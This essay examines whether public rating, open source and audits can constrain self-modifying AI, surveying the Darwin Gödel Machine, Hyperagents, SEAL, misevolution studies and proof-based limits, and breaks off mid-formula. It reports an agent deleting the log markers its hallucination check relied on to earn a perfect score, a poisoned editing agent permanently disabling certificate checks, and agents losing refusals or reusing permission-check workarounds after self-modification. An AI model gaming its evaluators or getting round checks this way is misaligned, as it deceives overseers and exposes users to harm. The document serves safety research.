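# Can human oversight and open auditing keep a self-modifying AI system within constraints?

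## What is being proposed, and what would it have to achieve?

A self-modifying AI system can change its own code, stored memory, weights (the learned numbers inside its neural network) or method of looking for improvements, and these changes affect how it behaves later. Researchers already build small systems like this, and some want to run larger ones across many machines with no single owner. The usual ways of assuring software, such as testing and approving a finished program before release, rely on the program staying the same. They fit self-modifying systems badly because the version running a month later may be one that nobody has tested.

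One family of proposals would keep a self-modifying AI system within constraints by opening it to outsiders. In such a system, several thousand copies of an AI agent might run on computers that belong to volunteers, universities and firms. Each copy does work for its users and edits its own source code between jobs. Users score the work, and the scores determine which edited version spreads to the other machines. Anyone can read the source code, and inspectors independent of the developers periodically examine the system and the organisation behind it.

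Parts of the proposed system exist. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes OmegaClaw, an agent that his team wrote in a programming language designed for self-modification. The agent can inspect and revise its own memory. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel gives an example of telling such an agent to download 25 of his papers, turn them into code, and extend itself. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that reads and edits its own code and keeps an archive of scored versions.

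### The system and its constraints

It helps to be exact about what changes. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, divide a self-modifying system into the policy $h$, which does the tasks; the bias $B$, meaning the choices that govern how the policy learns, such as which examples to train on; and the procedure $U$, which revises those choices. One cycle of improvement then looks like this:

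$$h_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1})$$

$$(B_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1})$$

In the first line, the learning process $\mathcal{A}$ runs under the current bias and turns the old policy and new experience $E$ into a new policy. In the second line, the current procedure uses feedback $F$ to produce a new bias and a new version of itself.

Pu and colleagues' worked example is a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. The agent might add a line to its standing instructions telling it to run the tests first, which changes $h$. It might change the rule that picks its training examples so that more of them involve missed tests, which changes $B$. Or it might replace the procedure that writes such rules, swapping a simple adjustment based on failure counts for a search over several candidate rules, which changes $U$. They reserve the name "recursive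 self-improvement" for systems that revise this procedure and then reuse it, though common usage also includes AI systems that build better successors. A human reviewer can judge a new line of instructions by reading it, but the effect of a new search procedure shows only in the edits it later produces.

A constraint is a stated limit on behaviour, such as "never pass a user's private data to a third party", that must still hold after every modification. Most of the difficulty comes from maintaining the limit through every change. Pu and colleagues propose a strict test in which a run passes only if every required property holds at every scheduled check. One leak by a version in the middle therefore fails the whole run, even if the first and last versions leak nothing.

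They also describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that shows how a breach can spread to later versions of a system. The system, Hyperagents, contains one agent that does tasks and another that edits both the task agent and its own editing procedure. The experimenters poisoned the benchmark with tasks that used self-signed certificates, which a program cannot check against a trusted authority. The editing agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks, which confirm a server's identity. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for new, harmless tasks. Further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark did not remove the instruction.

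### Who sees what, and what they can do about it

Human rating means collecting people's scores, votes or comparisons of a system's behaviour and using them to train the system, rank its versions or decide which version survives. Raters see the system's outputs and influence it through selection. A version they mark down does not spread, provided that their ratings decide which versions survive. The evaluator is the test, model or group of people whose score determines whether a modification stays, so a rating scheme makes the public all or part of the evaluator. In the certificate case, a rater would have seen working code, and a non-specialist might have found no sign in the output that the program no longer checked whom it was communicating with.

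In an external audit, people who do not work for the developer examine the system or the developer itself. Auditors can in principle see far more than raters can, including logs, training data, weights, internal test results and how the organisation makes decisions. Unless a law, a contract or the network's own rules give them more power, they can only disclose what they find, and somebody else has to act on it.

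Public code is source code, and sometimes logs and weights, that anyone may read and usually copy. Readers who dislike a new version can decline to run it. On a network with many owners, that refusal could stop a change from spreading, but only if new versions wait for the operators' consent. Readers can also start a fork, an independent copy that its new owner may change. Forking is also a risk, because the new owner can remove the constraint.

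Combining the checks helps only where they miss different things. Someone who reads the code might have found the certificate instruction that a rater could not see, and an auditor might find a fault in the training data that appears in neither the output nor the code. But reading source code does not explain what a set of weights will do, and raters and auditors who rely on the same misleading test results will make the same mistake.

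### The case for the proposal

Researchers have proposed openness as a safety measure before. On his website, Goertzel points to a 2008 conference paper on open-source AI by Bill Hibbard and to a petition for transparent AI. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) is the fullest early statement of the idea. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level, and "Friendliness" is the older term for acting to people's benefit. Goertzel and Pitt were building OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, at the time.

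The proposal aims at "biasing the odds" in favour of an advanced system staying friendly, rather than proving that it will. A proof would need large advances in several branches of mathematics and a formal definition of friendliness, though moral philosophers have never managed to formalise human morality. If the proof depended on the system's surroundings, it would also need a formal description of the physical world.

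They favor open development partly because it helps people find errors. They cite the open-source maxim that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow, and add that outside theorists can find specific flaws only in a design they can see. They also distrust closed development, because someone could subvert a closed group's leaders, a member could defect for money or power, or an outside force could seize the work. They weigh these risks against the danger that a malevolent group forks the public project. They observe that terrorist groups have made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in print, and guess that this is for a sociological reason, since people who join such groups are seldom able to turn published research into working machines. They admit that they cannot quantify this. A capable public AI system might also supply that missing skill, so the observation is less reassuring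 now than it was in 2012. They conclude that neither approach is a panacea.

The proposal most relevant to self-modification is that early self-improvement should be slow and involve many people. Goertzel and Pitt want as little of it as possible to happen in isolation, which they note is nearly the opposite of "boxing", or sealing an AI system off from the world. They imagine many people teaching the system in parallel through characters in virtual worlds and giving feedback on the ethics of its actions, perhaps with more weight for teachers whom other players seem to accept. This is an early form of human rating. The approach depends, they say, on the system having a strong built-in motivation to consult others before it changes itself. That dependence is awkward because a self-modifying system might change that motivation.

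They also wrote that progress toward AGI was still slow enough for ethical theory to keep up, and urged an early start while slow hardware limited the pace. By June 2026, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel was describing the early stages of recursive self-improvement as already visible.

The 2026 essay is a reply to Anthropic, which wanted the world to build the means for a verified pause in frontier AI development, and to OpenAI, which wanted the United States to lead and defensive uses of AI to outpace offensive ones. Goertzel answers that a pause is enforceable only if advanced AI needs giant data centres, which governments can find and watch. If it can run on scattered ordinary machines, as he intends for his own Hyperon system, governments have no such sites to monitor. The choice between open and closed AI then largely disappears, and what remains is to choose what kind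 of distributed system the world gets. He thinks publishing weights alone is a poor option because anyone can download them and train the safety behaviour away. He prefers a network whose reasoning people can inspect step by step, whose changes they can audit, and whose direction the participants decide together. He argues that such a network's aims are some blend of its members' aims, whereas a company answers to its shareholders and a state pursues its own dominance.

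He also deliberately chooses a weak constraint. The system must never destroy or egregiously harm humanity, a condition he calls "acatastrophe", but it need not share human values in general.

The person making this argument designed the system he recommends. His first step, that the dependence on giant data centres will end, is conditional on his team reaching AGI with Hyperon. His claim that the reasoning can be inspected is stronger for Hyperon's logical inferences, which are explicit, than for the OmegaClaw agents, which wrap that machinery around large language models whose weights no one can read in the same way.

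Goertzel acknowledges that decentralisation is not automatically safe, that it excludes some failures and permits others, and that a determined state might rebuild enough of the network's advantage outside it. A breakaway group might need an edge in only one field, such as engineered biology, to do irreversible harm. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes cryptographic secret-sharing to make it hard to take a working fork out of the network. Overall, he argues that an open, inspectable network is a better bet than a closed system run by a company or government, and better than a crowd of published models that nobody can inspect.

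### Three objections

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Any check that decides which version of a system is kept can be gamed this way, because repeated self-modification is a search for versions that pass it. Pu and colleagues report a case in which AI-written code reviews grew more favourable while the code got worse. In a study by Guo and colleagues, systems wrote their own tests and kept passing them while their performance on sealed deployment tests declined. Acceptance tests from outside the system reduced the regressions, which gives some support to the case for evaluation. The evaluators in these studies were programs. Human evaluators notice nonsense that a fixed test would pass, but they also reward answers that merely please them.

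Capture is control of a rating or auditing process by a party whose interests it was meant to check. It can happen even when the measure is sound, through influence over the people who apply it. Goertzel concedes that when votes are weighted by financial stake, the largest holders can take over the vote, and he calls capture of governance "a live, unsolved engineering problem". Part of his intended remedy is reputation systems, which weight votes by a participant's record. Fake participants can also be used to capture a vote, and he grants in his sequel that "a quorum is no protection if you can manufacture the quorum". Auditors can depend on the developer for money or access, and a public codebase may have thousands of readers but only a handful of people who decide which changes go in. The defenders' best reply is that closed organisations suffer capture too, and fewer outsiders are in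 a position to notice it.

The speed objection is that there will not be enough reviewers, even if they are honest and the measure is sound. Goertzel quotes Anthropic's warning of self-updates "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". The news magazine Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers use AI to write more than 80 percent of the code for their AI systems, but must check it line by line because the AI too often invents something that does not work. Checking code there therefore still takes a lot of work, even though AI has made writing it much easier. In response to the objection, Goertzel proposes building systems that improve in small, readable steps, so that people can follow gains as they happen. Small steps make each review easier, but they may also require more reviews.

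### Guarantee, better odds, or timely detection

Defenders and critics often judge the checks by different standards. The most demanding standard is a guarantee, meaning an argument that no later version of the system will violate the constraint, under stated assumptions. A single counterexample within those assumptions defeats it. Goertzel and Pitt do not claim a guarantee, so showing that raters can err or that a reader can miss a bug does not refute them.

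They claim that the checks make a violation less likely. Testing this requires comparing the same system with and without the checks over a stated time span. If each modification independently has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking the constraint, the chance that the constraint survives 1,000 modifications is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. If checks cut the risk per modification to one in 10,000, survival rises to about 90 percent. If the system with checks then makes 10,000 modifications, survival falls back to about 37 percent. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows how faster modification can cancel a gain in safety. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that anyone can estimate how far their methods would shift the odds for advanced AGI. Measurement is possible for the smaller systems that exist now. Pu and colleagues recommend running the improvement process many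 times and reporting the share of runs in which every requirement held at every check.

Detection in time to reverse the change is a different kind of standard, since it allows violations to happen. Someone has to notice the violation, decide to act and restore a sound version before the harm becomes permanent. Restoring an old copy of the program may not be enough. Pu and colleagues point out that a bad change can persist in memories, merged weights, tools the system has built and processes it has handed to others, and that a correction has to reach all of them. Effects outside the system need separate remedies. Goertzel contrasts a hacked computer, which people can patch, with a released virus, which they cannot recall. Catching violations within a day might therefore be good enough for a constraint on the quality of code or advice, but a constraint against helping to make a pathogen requires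 prevention, because detection after the event is close to worthless.

Evidence on the last two standards is limited so far. Pu and colleagues examined studies of six systems that revise and reuse their own improvement procedures, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. The studies gave more direct evidence about gains in ability than about whether constraints held or human intervention still worked across successive versions.

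## How do AI systems modify themselves today?

Most of the self-modifying systems that researchers have built change the scaffold, the ordinary program that gives a model its prompts, tools, memory and control flow, and leave the model itself unchanged. A scaffold is text, so people can read each change and compare one version with the next. Other systems update the model's weights or add to a stored memory. At AI companies, current models also help write the code for the next ones.

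The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent mentioned earlier, is the best-documented system that edits its own scaffold. It came from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would change itself only after proving that the change helps, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes.

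### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with a single, deliberately simple agent, a short program built around a frozen language model, whose weights stayed the same throughout. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole.

Each of 80 iterations starts with the choice of a parent from an archive of the working agents produced so far. An agent's chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has. If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of the test tasks and has $n_i$ working children, its weight is

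$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

and its chance of selection is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children yet has a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth of them has a weight of about 0.05, and so does an agent that solves half but already has nine children. No agent's chance falls to zero unless its score is perfect, so the search can return to a weak early version and build on it. A flaw in an old agent can come back the same way.

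Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, and that copy is the child.

The child first attempts 10 coding tasks, which test whether it can still edit code. Children that pass attempt 50 more, and the strongest on SWE-bench attempt another 140. A child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system discards the rest, which made up nearly half of all children on SWE-bench.

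Automatic tests decided what entered the archive, and no person approved anything in this cycle. The researchers did run the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect, and monitored scores and code changes.

They used two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix real problems that users have reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot sets programming exercises in several languages. These are the shares of tasks solved, with the Polyglot figures coming from a 50-task subset:

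| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent from the full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent when the starting agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent without the archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent when the top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

On the whole Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

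The full system did best, but much of its gain did not require self-improvement in the strict sense. When the starting agent wrote every modification, later agents' gains in editing skill could not feed back into the process, yet the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. That leaves 11 points for self-improvement, though some of those may reflect higher spending. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for each of the versions without self-improvement or without the archive. Removing the archive lowered the score far more than removing self-improvement did, because each new agent then replaced the last one and a single bad edit hampered every agent after it.

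The edits are the sort a human engineer might make. Agents learned to view a file by line numbers and to replace one piece of text instead of the whole file. They also began attempting a task several times, with another model choosing the best attempt. Many of the benefits carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. When the researchers swapped in other models, it scored little more than one percentage point above the starting agent.

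The model that diagnosed failures had access to the private tests that decide whether a SWE-bench solution counts, so it could have helped the child cheat by steering it toward writing in the answers. The researchers checked logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of this.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers later variations on this method, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of an agent's descendants to help guide the search, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works. When a system changes itself in the middle of a task, outsiders have no pause between versions to examine the new one.

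### The agent that removed the markers

The researchers also used the same loop to try to fix a fault. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, although none had run. According to Sakana AI, these invented logs stayed in the agent's context, so the agent continued as if its code changes had passed their tests.

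To measure the fault, the researchers had the agent's program write markers into the log whenever a tool ran. A checking function then searched the model's own text for those markers, which would appear there only if the model had imitated a tool call instead of making one. An agent earned one point on a task for avoiding such imitations, and a second point if every call to the model also used tools. Its score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

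The researchers told the agents not to change the markers. They also hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, because they had found that the agents cheated more often when the functions were visible.

Over 150 iterations the run produced two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool result when no tool had run. Agent 114 reached the perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, by removing the code that wrote the markers. With no markers in the log for the model to imitate, the checking function found nothing and reported success, although the model was still inventing results.

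The edit replaces the markers with a neater record of each tool's name, input and result, and the comment beside it reads "Use structured format instead of text markers". It does not look like sabotage, and a reviewer who did not know what the markers were for might well have approved it as routine cleanup. It is hard to tell from the code whether any of the model's reasoning was aimed at the check. That makes no difference to selection, because the loop favours high scores and this edit produced one.

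The researchers caught the problem by reading the record of changes. The archive keeps every agent's ancestry and the exact lines each modification added or removed, so they could trace a perfect score to one edit and see what that edit had removed. Sakana AI credits this traceable history for the quick discovery. The agents could edit their own code but not the archive.

Still, the record was useful only because someone who knew how the check worked read it. The automatic score ranked agent 114, which had cheated, above agent 96, which had not. If the loop had run unattended, it would have treated the cheat as its best result. One run on three tasks is too little evidence to show how common this is, but the conditions favoured the overseers, who had designed the test themselves and were reviewing a readable change to a small program.

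### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that proposes what to improve next is fixed, and the researchers wrote it for coding. This works because editing its own program is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying itself. Improvement in other domains doesn't carry over in this way. An agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, would not get better at rewriting its code as a result.

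*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the fixed step editable too. (Jenny Zhang is the first author of both papers.) The system, which is the one from the certificate experiment described earlier, combines a task agent and a self-editing "meta agent" in a single program called a hyperagent. The meta agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the codebase, along with access to earlier agents and their results. The system can now revise the procedure that produces revisions, which is $U$ in the earlier notation.

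Some parts remain out of its reach:

| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Task agent's prompts, tools and control flow | Editable | Editable |
| Agent's own memory and logging | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that proposes modifications | Partly fixed | Editable |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in one side experiment |
| Evaluator and test tasks | Fixed | Fixed |
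| Underlying model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Number of iterations and time limits | Fixed | Fixed |

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues keep the last group fixed for safety, to prevent the system from gaming its evaluation, and to make runs comparable. But a fixed evaluator is of limited use if the system can alter the evidence being evaluated. In the case of the removed markers, the agent could rewrite the logging code that produced the evidence, although the checking function was also out of its reach.

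The researchers ran each experiment five times and report medians. On coding, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. They also improved on two tasks the older system was not designed for. Their accuracy at predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 71 percent. Their score for writing reward functions, the formulas that rate a simulated robot's behaviour during training, rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

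The starting score of zero on paper review exaggerates the gain. The first agent failed because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement was learning to use that format. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median of zero on both tasks. After the researchers adapted its fixed step by hand, it reached 59 percent on paper review and 0.348 on robotics. Hyperagents still scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. So far, the editable procedure has performed about as well as human engineering, but not clearly better.

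A transfer experiment gives better evidence that the system had improved how it makes improvements. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 iterations to produce a program that grades solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. None of the hyperagents had worked on this task before. Test accuracy rose from zero to 63 percent. The original meta agent had a median gain of zero in the same number of iterations.

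They then transferred each half of the hyperagent separately. The evolved meta agent alone gave a gain of 62 points, while the evolved task agent alone gave 10, with a very wide margin of error. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the rewritten improvement procedure.

The tools the meta agents had built for themselves included a performance tracker and a memory file. In one entry, the system wrote that its latest paper reviewer was accepting 94 percent of papers, attributed this to an over-correction in the previous version, and set a new rule to reject borderline cases. Such notes would be useful to an auditor, but the system can also rewrite them.

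The advantage from transferred improvements shrank with more time. When the researchers let the whole program keep changing for 200 iterations, hyperagents that started with those improvements reached 64 percent on mathematics grading and those that started from scratch reached 61 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is better evidence that transferred improvements speed up learning on a new task than that gains compound.

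Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that they have not demonstrated self-accelerating improvement. Their models, tasks and evaluation methods were fixed, and progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations. They also measure progress by iteration, but an evolved agent may make more model calls per iteration, so equal numbers of iterations may use different amounts of computing. They hid the final test tasks from the agents, but acknowledge that an agent could still game the training tasks.

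The researchers chose which parts to keep fixed, and they have begun to relax those limits. In the side experiment, they let the system rewrite the rule for choosing parents. With this change, it averaged 0.491 across paper review and robotics, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-designed rule, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that future versions might also modify their evaluation methods, the environment they run in and eventually their hardware. Each of these steps would let the system change something that human overseers now rely on being fixed.

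### Changing weights and memory

A system that retrains itself produces new weights, which are much harder to inspect than a new scaffold. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built such a system, called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material. Given a passage of text, the model writes out a list of things that follow from it. A training step then adjusts the weights on that list:

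$$\theta' = \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, SE)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the old weights, $SE$ for the material the model wrote (its "self-edit"), and SFT for supervised fine-tuning, or further training on examples. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop rewards self-edits that led to better answers, training the model to write more like them.

This raised accuracy on the questions from 33.5 to 47.0 percent, a better result than training text from GPT-4.1 produced. In a second experiment, a small model chose how to transform example puzzles and which training settings to use on them. It wrote five self-edits for each of eight test puzzles, and 29 of the 40 attempts (72.5 percent) succeeded, compared with 20 percent before the outer loop had trained it to write self-edits. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with suitable training,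 and settings designed by people still did better.

SEAL changes itself within narrow bounds. A self-edit could in principle be any program, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains, but SEAL's self-edits can only supply training data and settings to a fixed update procedure. A reviewer could read the data and settings but could not tell from them how the new weights would behave on unrelated requests.

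Safety can decline while a system is training on something harmless. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models before and after several kinds of self-modification. Some had been trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. The method does not aim at harmful behaviour, yet every Absolute-Zero model the researchers tested became less safe. When they ran the training themselves and measured safety every 10 steps for 200 steps, they found a gradual decline.

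An agent for operating computers changed in a similar way after it trained on increasingly difficult tasks generated from its own failures. It began carrying out harmful instructions that it had refused before the training, and it stopped avoiding phishing websites.

Memory alone can have this effect, with the weights untouched. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent work through SWE-bench for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had used. They then put those strategies in its prompt and gave it requests for harmful code:

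| Response to harmful requests | Before | With stored strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |

This is a large loss for an agent that had only been fixing software bugs. However, the result comes from one agent and one model, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of adding more text to the prompt.

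Stored experience can also lead an agent to act badly. The researchers wrote 40 short histories of an agent's past actions and the feedback each action received, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave leading models a new request along with them. In more than 60 percent of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. One customer-service agent offered refunds nobody had asked for. A medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the figure measures how easily misleading memories steer these models, not how often ordinary use would create such memories.

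Faults can also persist through tools. Agents that built and reused their own tools produced potential security holes in over 76 percent of cases, and agents that looked for tools online failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93 percent of the time. If agents share tools on a network, both faults could spread well beyond the agent that introduced them.

Whether a bad action affects an AI system's later behavior depends on what the system stores. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses the workaround once and stores nothing, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score, and applies it in later jobs. If somebody then trains a new model on the records of those jobs, the new model may learn the workaround too, and deleting the skill from the old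 agent will not remove it from the new model.

### Models that help to build their successors

AI companies already use current models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's developers have AI write most of their code, and a model can also generate training data for a later model. This process produces a new model instead of editing a running program, but the new model can inherit behaviors from the old one.

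Gong and colleagues compare self-improving systems partly by how much each can change and how much of the improvement cycle runs without outside intervention. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs almost the whole cycle by itself but can edit only a small program. A company, by contrast, can change everything about its next model, including the weights, training data and tests, but people still check the code and decide what to release. Human checks therefore fit naturally into company development, but they have far more to cover.

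Reading the code and data may not reveal what passes from one model to the next. Gong and colleagues cite research on "subliminal learning", in which a model acquires a trait from data that another model generated, even though the trait is not explicit in the data. They also warn that two generations with the same fault may both have picked it up from a common source, so the resemblance does not prove that one inherited it from the other. Establishing where a trait came from requires records of the origin of each piece of data and code, and independent tests of the later model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive supplied such records for a few hundred lines of scaffold, but a company would need them for its code, its datasets and every model that contributed to either.

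## Can constraints be proved or fixed in advance?

Records such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive help people find a bad change after the system has made it. A proof could rule out the change beforehand, providing the guarantee that Goertzel and Pitt thought unattainable. Researchers have learned a good deal about what such a proof would need, but most people who build self-modifying systems have settled for the simpler method of putting part of the system where the system cannot edit it.

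### A machine that proves each change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the original Gödel machine, which runs two programs side by side, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which measures how well things are going. This measure is usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

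The searcher looks for a candidate rewrite together with a proof of this statement:

$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the current code and go on searching})$$

When the machine finds such a proof, it runs the rewrite. The expected utility of not rewriting yet already includes any better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so a rewrite that passes is also better than waiting. The machine can replace any part of itself this way, including the proof searcher. It can also replace its utility function, but only if the change scores higher under the old one.

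The design protects a constraint only as far as the utility function does. Even if the function heavily penalizes leaks of private data, the machine may accept a rewrite that makes leaks slightly more likely, because the expected gain elsewhere is larger. A strict limit would have to be part of the statement that the machine proves. Schmidhuber also notes that in some simple environments the machine does best by deleting most of its software, including the proof searcher, after which nothing would check later changes.

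Some of the proofs are easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that the rewrite is worth making without calculating its exact utility. But nobody has produced a useful proof of this kind for a complex system, largely because of the axioms it would require. An agent that answers email would need axioms for how its users, other programs and the web respond to its actions, and any proof would be only as reliable as those axioms. If the agent contained a language model, the proof would also have to connect billions of learned numbers to success on future tasks.

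Even with good axioms, the proof may be too long to find. Schmidhuber accepts that a machine with limited time and memory must skip every improvement it cannot prove within those limits. He also accepts Kurt Gödel's result that some true statements have no proof in a given formal system.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a limit on checking what programs compute. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

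A small program shows why. Suppose somebody has written a procedure called `gate` that always finishes and always answers correctly whether a program will leak private data. Now consider this program:

```
program q:
    if gate(q) says "safe":
        publish the user's data
    otherwise:
        stop
```

By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program `q` can obtain its own source code and run the gate on it. `q` then publishes the data if the gate returns "safe" and stops harmlessly if it returns "unsafe". The gate is wrong in both cases, so no gate can judge every program correctly.

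Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply this construction to self-modification in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They call a gate sound if it accepts only changes that improve the system, and complete if it never rejects such a change. For any gate that always finishes, they construct a change that is an improvement if and only if the gate rejects it, so no such gate can be both sound and complete. Letting the gate make random decisions does not help, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time. The weaker goal of finding one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one is also unattainable. They acknowledge that the mathematics is classical, and they checked the main theorems with a proof assistant.

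The theorem excludes only a procedure that works for every program, so many things can still be proved. A gate can be sound if it is allowed to reject good changes. For example, it might accept only programs written in a language that has no instruction for using the network, so those programs cannot send data over it. People can also prove things about particular programs. Anyone who reads `q`, for instance, can see exactly how it behaves after each answer.

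Another way out is to limit the question. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be both sound and complete if it runs each of a finite list of candidates for a fixed number of steps and judges only what happens in those steps. The guarantee doesn't cover later behavior, so a program that behaves well for a million steps and leaks data on the next one passes a million-step test. Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates in which each update raises the limited score and lowers the true one, so a gate that applies the limited score correctly can still approve a steady decline in the true score.

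The theorem shows that programs like `q` exist. How much this matters in practice depends on whether a system would ever write one. A search with no information about its gate might never find one. But a system that keeps whatever passes the gate has an incentive to model it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cheated more often when they could see the checking functions.

### Proofs about small changes and small parts

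Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, compares two kinds of gate over a long series of changes. A classifier looks at some features of a change and guesses whether it is safe. A verifier accepts a change only when it can prove that the change is safe. Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that a classifier accepts an unsafe change at step $n$, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) the chance that it accepts a safe one. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features the classifier sees, then

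$$\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad 0<\beta<1$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on how much they overlap. To keep the total risk finite over an endless series, $\delta_n$ has to shrink. For most plausible rates of shrinking, the bound then forces the classifier to stop accepting improvements almost entirely.

In Scrivens's example, the error rates can total no more than 1 over a million steps. Under that limit, a classifier can accept at most about 87 safe changes, while a verifier accepts about 500,000. The limit of 87 applies if safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation on the classifier's measure. If they differ by three, the same formula gives about 40,000, so the gap between classifier and verifier depends heavily on how easy unsafe changes are to recognise. Scrivens reports much smaller differences, below 0.1, in three test systems.

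The verifier accepts a change only if it is too small to reach unsafe behaviour. If the current version is a margin $m$ away from unsafe behaviour, and a change of size 1 in the weights can move its behaviour by at most $L$, then any change smaller than $m/L$ is safe. Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by adjusting 147,456 added weights. The verifier accepted 35.2 percent of safe changes and no unsafe ones, but this depended on an estimate of $L$. With a proved value, the method worked only up to 17,408 weights. It also needs a starting point already known to be safe and a formal definition of "unsafe", and few of the constraints people care about have such a definition.

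It is easier to prove things about the ordinary software around a model than about the model itself. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a program for running agents and a list of safety conditions that the program's developers re-check at every release. It also reports a machine-checked proof that the agent cannot bypass the program's control layer. The proof concerns a formal model of the layer, so it applies to the running program only if the formal model describes that program correctly. The proof shows that actions go through the control layer, but not that the layer's rules are good.

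### Can a system vouch for its successor?

A system that reasons by proof faces a further difficulty when it replaces itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

Suppose a system accepts an action only if a formal theory $T$ proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. Because the successor is faster, it will find proofs that the current system has not seen. To approve it, the current system would have to show that whatever $T$ proves to be safe really is safe:

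$$T \vdash \Box_T\,\mathrm{Safe}(b) \rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(b) \quad \text{for every action } b$$

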